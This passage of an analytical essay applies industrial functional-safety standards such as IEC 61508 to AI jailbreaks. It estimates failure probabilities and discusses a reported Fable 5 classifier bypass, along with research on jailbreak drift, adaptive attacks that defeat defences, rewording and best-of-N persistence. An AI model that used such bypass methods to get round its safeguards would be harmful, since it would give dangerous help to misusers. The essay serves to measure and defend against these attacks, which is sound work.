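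Such a list can also go out of date without any change to the model. Whether a vulnerability is high-risk depends on what other widely available models can find, so a competitor's new release could make a previously prohibited answer acceptable. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. Under its draft scale for grading jailbreaks, one that revealed the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, but one that reveals it today would score zero. Developers also change the boundary deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update after which the biology classifier blocks far fewer harmless requests. A count of failures therefore means little without the date and version of the specification used.

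### The retrained classifier and what it left

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It adds that, in a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

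The figure comes from Anthropic, the developer. Poireault (2026) puts it in quotation marks in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, whereas the security company F5 repeats it as fact in *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not*. Anthropic does not give the number of trials or explain whether a "case" is a new piece of code, a new wording or another try with the same prompt.

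Anthropic also reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This reported agreement does not extend to the 99% figure. It also covers both the old safeguards, which Amazon's technique had got past, and the new ones, so it cannot show that the repair worked.

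The remaining fraction of a per cent does not rule out a systematic fault, because the definition says that only a modification can eliminate the cause, not that every modification will. In conventional software, an engineer can sometimes correct one line and remove the fault for every input that triggered it. Retraining moves a decision boundary that nobody can inspect directly, and some inputs may stay on the wrong side. If the same few wordings get through every time, the old fault is still there with fewer triggers, but if every wording gets through once in a few hundred tries, the repair has lowered p. These cases need different tests, and a single percentage does not distinguish them. In both cases, the standards committee's reported belief that a change can permanently fix a systematic failure applies poorly to a retrained classifier.

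Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figure, if accurate, counts against the first claim. The company concedes the second, saying that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it does not say how much more often. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* objects that defensive work is now switched to Opus 4.8 whenever it triggers the classifier. By Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, so a blocked user may get much the same answer from the weaker model. The switch makes sense if the safety function is to withhold capabilities that only a Mythos-level model has, but it does little to stop people from finding these particular flaws.

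If we set aside the argument about the specification, the episode fits the definition fairly well. Anthropic almost certainly ran the technique many times before stating a blocking rate, so someone can reproduce it. Suspending everyone's access for 18 days did not remove the cause, and the eventual remedy was a design change. The evidence for a deterministic link is weaker, because nobody has published how often "fix this code" worked before the design change.

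The condition about copies needs some care, because Anthropic runs Fable 5 as an online service and could revise it after release. F5 contrasts this with another model, V3.2, whose known jailbreak still works. Mythos 5 shares Fable's underlying model, but reviewing the code would not have been a failure for Mythos, because Anthropic released it for such work. Similarly, under IADC's lexicon, a valve that fails to close is dangerous only if it belongs to a safety system that requires it to close.

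### A security breach?

Many people would call a jailbreak a security breach instead, and the best argument for this is that someone is often trying to cause it. A person can keep trying prompts until one works, whereas the pressure in a boiler doesn't depend on which pressures its valve would mishandle. The standards separate safety from security for a similar reason. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020) treats safety as protection from unintentional risks and security as defence against intentional threats. It offers guidance on applying IEC 61508 together with IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. IEC 61508 says that a security threat analysis should follow if malevolent action is a reasonably foreseeable security threat, as it plainly is for a public chatbot.

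But the definition of a systematic failure concerns the cause inside the system, not the intent of the person who sends the prompt. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) describes how an attacker who exploits a vulnerability in a control system can make the machine lose its ability to operate safely. If that vulnerability came from a design mistake, the event is both a security breach and a systematic failure. Some jailbreaks also have no attacker. A programmer might type "fix this code" during ordinary work and receive the same output that alarmed the White House.

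Labelling jailbreaks a security problem leads developers to study who might attack and with what resources, invite outsiders to report weaknesses, and patch quickly. Much of Anthropic's response fits this pattern. It opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks, began setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the main reporting channels, and promised to notify the government of significant findings. It had already required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could investigate attacks.

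Labelling jailbreaks only as a security problem is risky. The OPC Foundation, which publishes specifications for exchanging industrial data, has a functional-safety specification that assumes other measures have already reduced the risk of attack, and its compliance tests exclude security. This separation is reasonable for equipment that mainly responds to physical conditions. If an AI developer copied it, an assessor could approve safeguards without attempting a single jailbreak, even though those safeguards are mainly meant to resist people seeking harmful help.

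### A design that works as built?

Another description is "functional insufficiency", a term from the 2022 road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. It means that the intended function is inadequate and creates a hazard even though nothing has malfunctioned. For example, an automatic braking system whose camera and software both work as built might still miss a pedestrian in low sun.

This suits language models in one respect, because no engineer wrote a rule that allowed "fix this code" and forbade "review the code for security issues". Training produced that boundary, and the safeguards may have behaved exactly as training shaped them to. Moussouris told The Atlantic that the episode was "the model working as intended", by which she also meant that the design was adequate. Someone applying ISO 21448 would accept that the model worked as built but argue that the design was inadequate.

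IEC 61508 can cover the same cases without a new category, because its systematic failures include those caused by a wrong or incomplete specification. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, lists a missing requirement and poor verification among the causes. If the developer should have anticipated a harmful request and did not, the resulting failure is systematic even though the model did what its training led it to do. "Systematic failure" therefore seems the better general term for the defect behind a jailbreak, as long as someone can say what the safeguards should have done.

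ISO 21448 is still useful for the work it prescribes. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as the low sun, and then improve the function or restrict its use. Sending doubtful requests to Opus 4.8 is one such restriction. Developers must also argue that the risk from conditions they have not found is acceptably low, and they can set a numerical target for the supporting tests. An assessor following IEC 61508 would check whether the developer used suitable techniques to design and test the classifier. An assessor following ISO 21448 would also check how widely the developer had searched for prompts that defeat it, and how often new ones were still turning up when the search ended.

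## Can a systematic failure have a probability?

IEC 61508 gives no failure rate for systematic failures, so if jailbreaks belong in that class, it gives none for jailbreaks either. Some engineers draw a stronger conclusion, that no such rate can exist. Their argument has four steps:

1. All software failures are systematic.
2. A systematic failure is deterministic, so a program that fails on an input fails on it every time.
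3. Nothing about a deterministic failure is random.
4. Statistics describe random events, so they do not apply to software failures.

The notes to the standard's definitions establish the first claim, and the second holds for any ordinary program that starts each run in the same state. Ladkin rejects the third in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*. He argues that although the program's response to an input is fixed, the inputs may arrive at random, in which case the failures they trigger also occur at random.

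*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* illustrates this with an urn of coloured balls. After each run of a program, someone writes the input on a ball, colours the ball white if the output was right or black if it was wrong, and drops it into the urn. The same input always has the same colour, but a ball drawn at random is black with a probability equal to the share of black balls in the urn.

Even engineers who doubt that anyone can measure very high software reliability accept that software failures can have a probability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) write that a program is simply correct or incorrect, and that its reliability is meaningless in that sense. But they add that its environment supplies a random sequence of inputs, so the system as a whole produces errors at random.

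The standard's note that systematic failures "cannot be accurately predicted" is therefore best read as meaning that their probability is hard to estimate. That probability exists once someone has specified how often each input occurs.

### The operational profile

Engineers call that specification the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses it to write the probability of failure on demand as a sum:

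PFD = Σ P(x) · fail(x)

P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x. The term fail(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every possible demand.

Take the pressure vessel whose controller misreads very fast rises in pressure, and suppose that two plants use the same controller.

| Type of demand | fail(x) | P(x) at plant A | P(x) at plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
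| Slow rise | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Fast rise | 0 | 0.18 | 0.0495 |
| Very fast rise | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

Only the last row contributes to the sum, so the software's PFD is 0.02 at plant A, in the SIL 1 band, and 0.0005 at plant B, in the SIL 3 band. Both plants run the same software with the same fault, so a failure probability for the software has no meaning unless the plant is specified.

For a language model that samples its answers, fail(x) is the probability that request x gets a harmful answer, so it can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are plain and succeed once in 10,000 tries, 9.5% use role-play and succeed once in 100, and 0.5% use a cipher that always works. The PFD is then 0.00009 + 0.00095 + 0.005, or about 0.006. The cipher accounts for more than four-fifths of that, although only 0.5% of harmful requests use it. If a popular website published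 the cipher and the cipher's share of harmful requests rose to 5%, the PFD would rise to about 0.05 without any change to the model.

Sorting requests into types also hides variation within each type. A calculator can ignore the spacing in a sum, but a language model may answer two equivalent wordings differently. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Testers who try one wording of each request therefore learn little about the others. Zhao proposes adding a second distribution for each type of request, covering the wordings people use.

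The PFD in this formula differs slightly from the average PFD in the SIL table, which is the share of time a system is unavailable. A program that gives a wrong answer is still available, so Ladkin calculates an average PFD of zero for software that restarts between demands, however often it is wrong. He finds no mismatch on the hourly scale, which is also the right scale for the safeguards of a popular AI service. An engineer can convert the probability of failure per demand to an hourly rate by multiplying it by the number of demands per hour.

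### How many tests without a failure

Suppose testers draw n demands from the operational profile and the system handles all of them correctly. They can calculate how large n must be for this result to support a claim that the failure probability is below some value p.

1. If the failure probability were exactly p, the system would pass one demand with probability 1 − p and pass n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
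2. The testers want such a system to have little chance of passing, so they require (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and n ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − p).

For p = 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, n is about 2,995 demands. For p = 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, it is about 46,050. When p is small, n is close to 3/p at 95% and 4.6/p at 99%, so claiming a p ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

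*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the software meets the target. The derivation above shows only that software which missed the target would have had at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test. To calculate the probability that the software meets the target, we also need some prior belief about its quality, which might come from evidence about how its developers worked.

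A test with exactly one failure can still support a claim that the probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻³, at 95% confidence, if it includes about 4,740 demands and the software stays unchanged. In practice, engineers usually repair the fault and have to start counting again.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions under which these numbers are valid. The main ones are as follows.

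- The test demands must follow the operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, not just similar. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The developer's records leave this mode out, so if the combination occasionally arises at a customer's plant, the software will fail there despite a perfect record.
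- Each demand must be independent of the others, with the same chance of failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program with a counter that overflows. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Chatbots also carry something over from one message to the next, so testers may need to count a whole conversation as one demand.
- The judge of failure must be correct every time. If a judge notices only half of all harmful answers, 2,995 apparently clean tests support a claim of one failure in 500 demands rather than one in 1,000.
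- The system must not change. For a language-model service, Zhao includes the model's parameters, the developer's standing instructions, the filters and the software that routes requests. Anthropic's retraining of the Fable 5 classifier would therefore have called for a new set of tests.

Even careful engineers can miss a violation. One developer had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on satellite positioning, and assured assessors that its software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, and would have failed the next day.

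### Statistical testing inside the standard

IEC 61508 does not apply the argument against statistics consistently. Annex D of Part 7, which is informative and so not required for compliance, gives guidance on estimating the integrity of existing software from its operating record. Daniels and Tudor reprint its table of the failure-free experience needed for each SIL. The table below compares those figures with the number of demands that Ladkin and Littlewood calculate for the least strict end of each SIL's band, all at 95% confidence.

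| SIL | Demands to show the band's upper limit | Demands in Annex D | Hours in Annex D, continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 3 million |
| 2 | 300 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

Annex D's figures for demands are ten times higher because they correspond to the strictest value in each band. A PFD just below 10⁻² is enough for SIL 2, but 3,000 demands without a failure support a claim of 10⁻³.

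Ladkin and Littlewood favour statistical evaluation but say the annex's information is sparse and sometimes misleading. They have heard from assessors that many developers want to "put in the numbers" and conclude that their software is good enough for some SIL. In one typical case, a client has a record of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3.

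It is hard to decide what counts as one input. An operating system accumulates state from the moment it starts, so everything it receives between start-up and shut-down forms a single long input. Such a sequence is very unlikely to occur twice, but the client would have to show that the new use will produce the same sequences with the same frequencies. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could do that. Yet the annex lists operating systems among the software for which its approach is particularly appropriate. Ladkin (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, takes this as a clear sign that the annex needs revising.

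Statistical testing has worked better on the protection systems of British nuclear power plants, according to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that it suits some nuclear systems because they start from a known state, monitor the plant for a short time, act if necessary and then reset, so one demand has no effect on the next. A chatbot answering a single question with no memory of earlier conversations resembles these systems more closely than an operating system does.

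### Putting systematic failures into the figures

The Norwegian petroleum industry widely uses the PDS method, the alternative calculation mentioned earlier that includes systematic failures. In the method's handbook, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2009), Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues complain that manufacturers often claim failure rates ten or more times lower than those plants have experienced. An important reason is that the manufacturers leave out systematic failures, which can be the largest contributor to the total. Hauge and colleagues also point out that failure rates from operating records include some systematic failures, whether or not the analyst intends it.

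The method separates systematic failures that a periodic test would reveal from those that appear only on a real demand. A detector left switched off after maintenance belongs to the first group, and a software error introduced by an update may belong to the second. For failures that tests miss, the analyst adds a fixed probability to the PFD. Suppose this is 0.001 for the position sensor discussed earlier, which had a hardware PFD of 0.0092 with yearly tests. The total would be 0.0102, just outside SIL 2. Testing every six months would reduce the total to 0.0056 but would not reduce the 0.001.

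That fixed probability is hard to obtain. Hauge and colleagues acknowledge that rates for systematic failures are often difficult to predict and depend on the application, and that records may omit software failures. They present their results as a basis for comparing designs and following trends, not as true values. The method is therefore more useful for choosing between two shutdown systems than for showing that one system meets an absolute limit.

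Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) make a similar case for machine-learned components in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They accept that such components fail systematically, but argue that some faults will almost certainly remain after development and that good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults will become active.

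Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on German public roads. It should miss fewer than 0.2% of signs without giving a warning, and they want 99.99% confidence that it meets this target. With 100,000 representative test images of stop signs, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149. A miss rate of exactly 0.2% would produce about 200 misses, so the limit is set about 50 lower to make it unlikely that a component passes by luck.

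Kläs and colleagues then drop the assumption that the car stays within the conditions of the test. It might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the component's intended scope, so they assume the worst, that it always fails there. If p_test is the upper bound from testing and q is the probability of being out of scope, the bound on the overall failure probability is:

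p_test · (1 − q) + q

With q = 0.0005, the tests must show a failure rate of about 0.0015 instead of 0.002. Engineers estimate q from records, such as where the vehicles have driven, and from expert judgement, because statistics alone usually cannot supply it. If q alone exceeds the target, testing cannot help, because even a component with no failures inside its scope will miss the target. This method would be hard to use for a public chatbot, whose scope is difficult to define because people can type anything.

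### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli object that testing would take too much time and money. They consider a flight system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, which means an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years, and they write that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

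They also reject two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In the data they use, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six versions as engineers removed its faults. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

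The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, run them together, and multiply their failure probabilities. Multiplying them is valid only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that simultaneous failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing the original claim directly. The same problems arise in multiplying the failure rates of refusal training and a classifier.

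Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a 1993 paper on validating extremely dependable software. Daniels and Tudor quote the paper's argument that even if the best design practices produced a sufficiently dependable system, nobody would know until it had been used very extensively. Littlewood and Strigini did not expect better mathematics to solve this. Regulators instead judged airliner software on other grounds, which Littlewood and Strigini thought provided far less assurance than was needed.

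These limits depend on the target. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can verify extreme reliability if a system receives inputs rarely and is quick to test. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would be 1.32 years. Language models are also quick to test because a developer can run many copies at once, and 46,050 requests are not many for a large company.

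The hourly targets are much harder to meet. Suppose again that a service receives 100 harmful requests an hour. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, so the safeguards must fail on fewer than one in ten million of these requests. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30 million tests without a failure, and SIL 4 would take about 30 billion. Sending 30 million requests may be feasible, but someone also has to judge the answers. If an automated judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, people would have to review about 3,000 false alarms, and they would still need evidence that the judge had not missed a real failure.

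Daniels and Tudor go further and object to the model itself. They argue that most software retains state and runs in changing surroundings, so its chance of failure varies, and that calculations treating it as constant lead to overconfidence. They accept the model in special cases, such as a simple interlock that stores nothing. They prefer the approach of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, which states that developing software to one of its levels does not give the software a failure rate. They also recommend mathematical proof where feasible.

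Daniels and Tudor disagree with Ladkin and Littlewood less than it seems, since both pairs would exclude the program with the overflowing counter. They differ mostly over how often real software meets the conditions. Daniels and Tudor's main evidence for the aviation approach is also a service record. They report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. They are inferring future safety from past operation, though without giving a number. The record also leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software did what its requirements specified and the requirements were dangerous. IEC 61508 would count those as systematic failures.

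### Reliability for particular users

Zhao applies the older theory of software reliability to language models and argues that their reliability is always relative to specified users and conditions. He cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and someone with the opposite mix about 59%. The study's own mixes were also illustrative, because nobody had measured what real users ask.

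He also distinguishes tests that find faults from tests that estimate reliability. Engineers choose difficult or suspicious inputs to find faults, but they need inputs that resemble ordinary use to estimate reliability. A test that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other, because engineers can infer little about how often a system fails from the number of faults in it.

Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that appears every five years would prevent ten times as many. Engineers can estimate reliability from a fault-finding test if they know how much more often each kind of input occurs in the test than in normal use and weight the results accordingly, but weighting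 can't make up for kinds of input that the test left out.

To show what a complete claim would look like, Zhao describes a customer-service model that handles billing disputes. One demand is one conversation, and a failure is a serious error such as wrong billing advice or the disclosure of private account details. The company will accept the model if the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound on the failure probability is below 2.5%. In Zhao's invented results, the estimate is 1.8% but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the model even though the estimate is below 2.5%. Zhao presents the method as a research programme, and nobody has yet tested all of it on a real service.

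He explicitly excludes security claims. Attackers can choose their inputs in response to the defences, so the risk they pose may not follow the operational profile the testers sampled from. He adds that a low average failure probability is not enough to show that a system is safe or secure. His approach could still apply to harmful answers that nobody is trying to obtain, such as those given to a programmer who types "fix this code" during ordinary work.

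## What an adversary does to a failure probability

The strongest argument against giving jailbreaks a failure probability is that adversaries change the mix of inputs. A PFD remains valid only while each kind of input stays about as common as it was, but people who want harmful help look for inputs on which the safeguards fail, reword requests after a refusal, and share whatever works. Zhao's method does not cover security claims, which excludes most of what people mean by a jailbreak.

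### Persistence, learning and sharing

Suppose that a model's safeguards fail on one harmful request in 10,000 and that attempts are independent. Someone who makes 10,000 attempts gets at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000, or about 63%. The PFD is still a valid measure here, because it remains 10⁻⁴ per attempt and anyone who knows the number of attempts can calculate the probability of at least one failure.

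An attacker who learns from refusals does more damage, because the attempts are then no longer independent. Suppose the attacker learns enough from each refusal to multiply the chance of success on the next attempt by 1.01. The first attempt still succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴, but the attacker reaches a 63% chance of at least one success after about 460 attempts instead of 10,000. The 1% improvement is invented, and a test with independent attempts could not measure the real one.

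Sharing a jailbreak changes the failure rate for the whole service. If someone publishes a technique that works 90% of the time, and 1% of harmful requests soon use it, those requests alone cause the safeguard to fail on 0.9% of all harmful requests.

| Type of harmful request | Success rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared technique | 0.9 | 0 | 1% |
| Everything else | 0.0001 | 100% | 99% |
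| Overall success rate | | 0.0001 | 0.0091 |

The new overall rate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.9%. That is 91 times the old rate and moves the safeguards from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 2 band, although nobody has changed them. On a service that receives 100 harmful requests an hour, dangerous failures rise from about one every four days to almost one an hour. The average also understates the success rate of someone who has the technique, whose first attempt works nine times in ten.

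The cipher in the earlier example already appeared in a small share of requests, so a large enough random sample would have included it, but no sample can include a technique that nobody has invented yet. Before someone invents one, testers might run the 46,050 failure-free requests needed to claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. Their results would still be correct afterwards, but only for the mix of requests people sent before the new technique appeared.

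Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of drift in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They reconstructed part of the data by sampling jailbreaks from a sharing website in proportion to users' votes. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to beat the detector, so the rise came only from changes in which jailbreaks were in circulation.

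An attacker who deliberately adapts to a defence can raise its failure rate far more. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them. The original evaluations had reported near-zero rates for the majority.

### Attackers as a population

One reply is that engineers can model attackers as a group, however inventive each one is. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) extended reliability theory in this way, with security breaches in place of failures and vulnerabilities in place of faults. The system's operating environment then includes attackers and their behaviour as well as ordinary use.

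Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a fixed operational profile never occurs in security, because attackers change which inputs are likely. Attackers invent methods that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined, so inputs that once seemed impossible become more likely. They also give up on methods that keep failing, so those become rarer.

But Littlewood and colleagues doubt that this rules out probability. Accidents also produce inputs that nobody anticipated, and to the system's owner an unforeseen attack looks much like an unforeseen accident. In both cases the owner is uncertain about what will arrive next, and probability can express that uncertainty. They treat these probabilities as degrees of belief, which can differ between people. For example, an attacker knows what she will try but not what will work, while the owner may know more about the system but doesn't know what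 she will try.

This is a fair answer to the objection that attackers are unpredictable, but a weaker one to the objection that they share jailbreaks. People copy a jailbreak that works, whereas an unusual pressure rise at one plant does not make the same rise more likely at other plants. A model of the attackers would have to include how they communicate, which Littlewood and colleagues list among the questions they cannot answer.

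### Effort in place of time

Hours of operation are a poor measure for deliberate attacks, because a system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues propose counting the attacker's effort instead. Effort can combine money, time, skill and experience, and includes practice on other systems. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e is:

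R(e) = P(E > e)

In the simplest case, each extra unit of effort has the same chance of success, whatever the attacker has already tried. Then R(e) = exp(−λe), where 1/λ is the average effort needed for a breach. If that average is 200 hours, the system withstands a 20-hour attack with probability 0.90 and a 200-hour attack with probability 0.37. The same formula applies to the person who made 10,000 attempts, each with a 10⁻⁴ chance of success, if effort is counted in attempts. The safeguards hold with probability 0.37 and fail with the 63% probability given earlier.

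This approach has an advantage for AI safeguards because R(e) describes the system under a stated amount of attacker effort, so nobody has to guess how many people will attack next month. Testers can also estimate effort directly, and some report the hours or dollars spent per jailbreak. But to use the hourly SIL scale, engineers need a failure frequency, so they would also have to know how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues leave this out because it is hard to find out and depends heavily on the application.

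They also give several reasons why the simple formula might be wrong:

- Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so the chance of success per unit of effort falls as they continue.
- Attackers learn from their own failures and other people's, which raises the chance of success.
- Under the formula, ten people who spend 20 hours each are equivalent to one person who spends 200. In practice, the ten might all try the same few ideas.
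- Some systems might withstand unlimited effort, in which case R(e) never falls to zero.

Falling returns and learning might roughly cancel out, which would make the simple formula a reasonable approximation. Littlewood and colleagues leave that question to experiment. In two later experiments, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues investigated how to measure effort and reward (*Towards operational measures of computer security*, 1995).

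In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases, which were learning, standard attacks and innovative attacks. They expected a high chance of success only during standard attacks. In that phase, the times between breaches followed the exponential pattern that the simple formula predicts, so they suggested that traditional reliability methods might apply. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), describes an experiment in which the attackers were undergraduates. The result is encouraging for ordinary attackers who use known methods, but it does not extend to the innovative phase, where a new class of jailbreak would come from.

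Copying is a more serious problem for the effort measure. Littlewood and colleagues define E as the effort needed for the first breach through a particular vulnerability, and they note that many more breaches may then follow with little effort. If someone spends 200 hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the next person needs only a minute to paste it, so the 200-hour figure no longer indicates how hard the safeguard is to breach. A new class of technique can also shorten the search.

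Littlewood and colleagues call their work tentative and recommend starting with systems that have modest security requirements, since only those would be breached often enough to study. The security requirements for AI safeguards against help with weapons of mass destruction are at the opposite extreme.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Another reply is that testers can extrapolate from near-failures. A jailbreak that the model refused in the test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, and testers can use those small chances to estimate the risk over a larger number of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting method based on this idea.

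1. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour.
2. They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top end.
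4. They extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest score among n queries.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose the line gives p = 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest query in 100 and p = 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is 1.5. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or about 0.017, for 100,000.

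Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's models. Another model wrote queries designed to obtain instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

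The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, while a SIL band spans a factor of ten. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test, which checked sampled answers for a keyword, had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the distribution, and they describe the adversaries in their misuse tests as non-adaptive. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. Their results therefore support forecasts for a larger number of similar requests, but do not show whether those forecasts hold if the requests change.

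In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on toxic prompts from real users. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. One possible reason for such errors is that the test set lacks a rare kind of input. They studied this in a game where a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

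They also drew the test set only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set from the others, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Better statistics might not help. If a model's scores on common inputs reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical overall and still have arbitrarily different extremes at a large enough scale.

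Their solution is to train the model until the forecast works. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. But they evaluated it only on the kinds of prompt used in training, so the result is no evidence about how well the forecast would work for a new class of technique.

### Repeated attempts and rewording

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to one fixed request, even when such answers are rare. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between that version and the original. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate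 probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, while ordinary sampling would need many thousands. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 0.19 with the worst rewording. An average over wordings understates the risk when attackers can keep whichever wording works best. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case well on unseen requests, but the seen and unseen requests came from a random split of one collection, so both sets contained the same kinds of request.

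Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict what an attacker gains from persistence. They give each harmful request its own probability of success per attempt and describe the spread of those probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If ASR@N is the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts, a small test with n attempts per request gives the forecast:

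ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

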